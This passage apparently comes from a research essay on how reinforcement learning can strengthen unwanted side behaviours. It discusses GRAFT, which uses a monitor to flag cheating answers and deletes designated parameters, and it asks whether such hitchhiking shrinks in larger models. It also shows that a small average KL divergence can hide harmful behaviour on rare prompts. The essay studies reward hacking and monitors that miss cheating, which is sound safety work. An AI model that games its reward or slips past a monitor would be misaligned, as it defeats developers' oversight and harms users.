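*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT, a method that tries to avoid that problem by removing behaviour without identifying every instance of it. A monitor flags answers that cheat, and updates from those answers change only a designated set of parameters, which the researchers delete after training. This could prevent even kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed, presumably because they relied on some of the same parameters. The result shows that overlap can also help developers, since removing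 one behaviour may also remove related ones. However, a hitchhiker that depends on the same parameters as the desired skill would be much harder to remove this way. Hu and colleagues tested only small models and simple monitors.

### Reasons to expect less hitchhiking at scale

Larger models should have less accidental overlap between unrelated behaviours (a smaller ⟨φ_a, φ_b⟩ in the derivation). They may also reach full reward with a smaller KL divergence from their starting point, which tends to go with less forgetting. Both effects would make hitchhiking less likely in a larger model.

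Errors that have nothing in common also tend to cancel. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examined RL that treated the model's most common answer to each problem as correct, even when it was wrong. This worked surprisingly well. Wrong answers were specific to individual problems and pushed the parameters in different directions, so their effects largely cancelled when an update combined many problems, while the effects of what the problems had in common added up. Gradient measurements in five models from two families supported this explanation, but the training runs were short and used only one model, with 4 billion parameters.

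For hitchhiking, this suggests that training on diverse tasks should average away most accidental side effects, but not those that many tasks share. If coding, mathematics and web research all reward confident answers, for example, all three would also strengthen anything that overlaps with confidence. Frontier RL might then have fewer random side effects than narrow RL on a small model, but a few systematic ones that are stronger.

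More training can also offset the advantage of size. Under the rule that accidental overlap falls with the square root of width, doubling a model's width reduces the typical overlap by about 30 per cent. Doubling the number of unrelated lessons increases their combined random effect by about 40 per cent, so doubling both leaves the total effect unchanged. Developers usually give their largest models more RL than small research models, so a smaller overlap per lesson does not guarantee a smaller total effect.

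A small average KL divergence offers less reassurance than it seems to, because an average can hide a large change on rare prompts. Suppose training raises a harmful behaviour from 0.1 to 50 per cent on one prompt in 10,000 and changes nothing else. The divergence on that prompt is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.001}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.999}\approx 2.76$$

but the average over all prompts is only 0.00028. By comparison, raising the accuracy on a task from 80 to 100 per cent takes a divergence of at least 0.22, about 800 times as much. If users sent the model 100 million prompts a day, 10,000 of them would be of the rare kind, and about 5,000 would get a harmful answer. The result linking divergence to forgetting also measured divergence on the training task, so it says little about prompts far from that task.

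Wide networks' better retention of rare examples can also be a disadvantage. If a few accidentally rewarded answers contain an unwanted habit, a large model might keep a trace of it through thousands of unrelated updates, and later examples could build on that trace. No experiment has tested this with unwanted behaviour, but the mechanism does not depend on whether the developers wanted the rare example.

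### Direct tests across model sizes

No published experiment appears to have measured hitchhiking in RL across a range of model sizes while holding the data and training method fixed. Soubki and colleagues come closest in subject, but they trained their 0.5- and 2-billion-parameter models on different tasks and measured different traits in each, so the results cannot be compared by size. *Wrong the Same Way* isolates parameter sharing, but only in a single tiny model. Reward-hacking experiments include much larger models, but they reward bad behaviour.

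Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in RL make a trait more or less common, and tests it in several RL setups. Similar measurements on models of several sizes could show whether an unwanted trait grew because it accompanied rewarded answers or for some other reason.

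A direct test would train several sizes of one model family on a harmless task, such as arithmetic, until all of them performed equally well. The best control would be a second run that randomly shuffles the rewards among the answers to each prompt. Shuffling keeps the sampling noise but removes any consistent link between answers and rewards. If a behaviour changes in the same direction across seeds in the real runs but not in the shuffled ones, noise can't be the cause. Checking whether the behaviour also varied with reward in the training answers would then help to show whether it changed because of that covariance or because it shares parameters with the task.

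Changes in rare behaviours would take the most answers to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, researchers would need about 235,000 answers from each of the two models being compared. A test of a few hundred prompts, which is typical of studies of emergent misalignment, would almost certainly miss such a rise.
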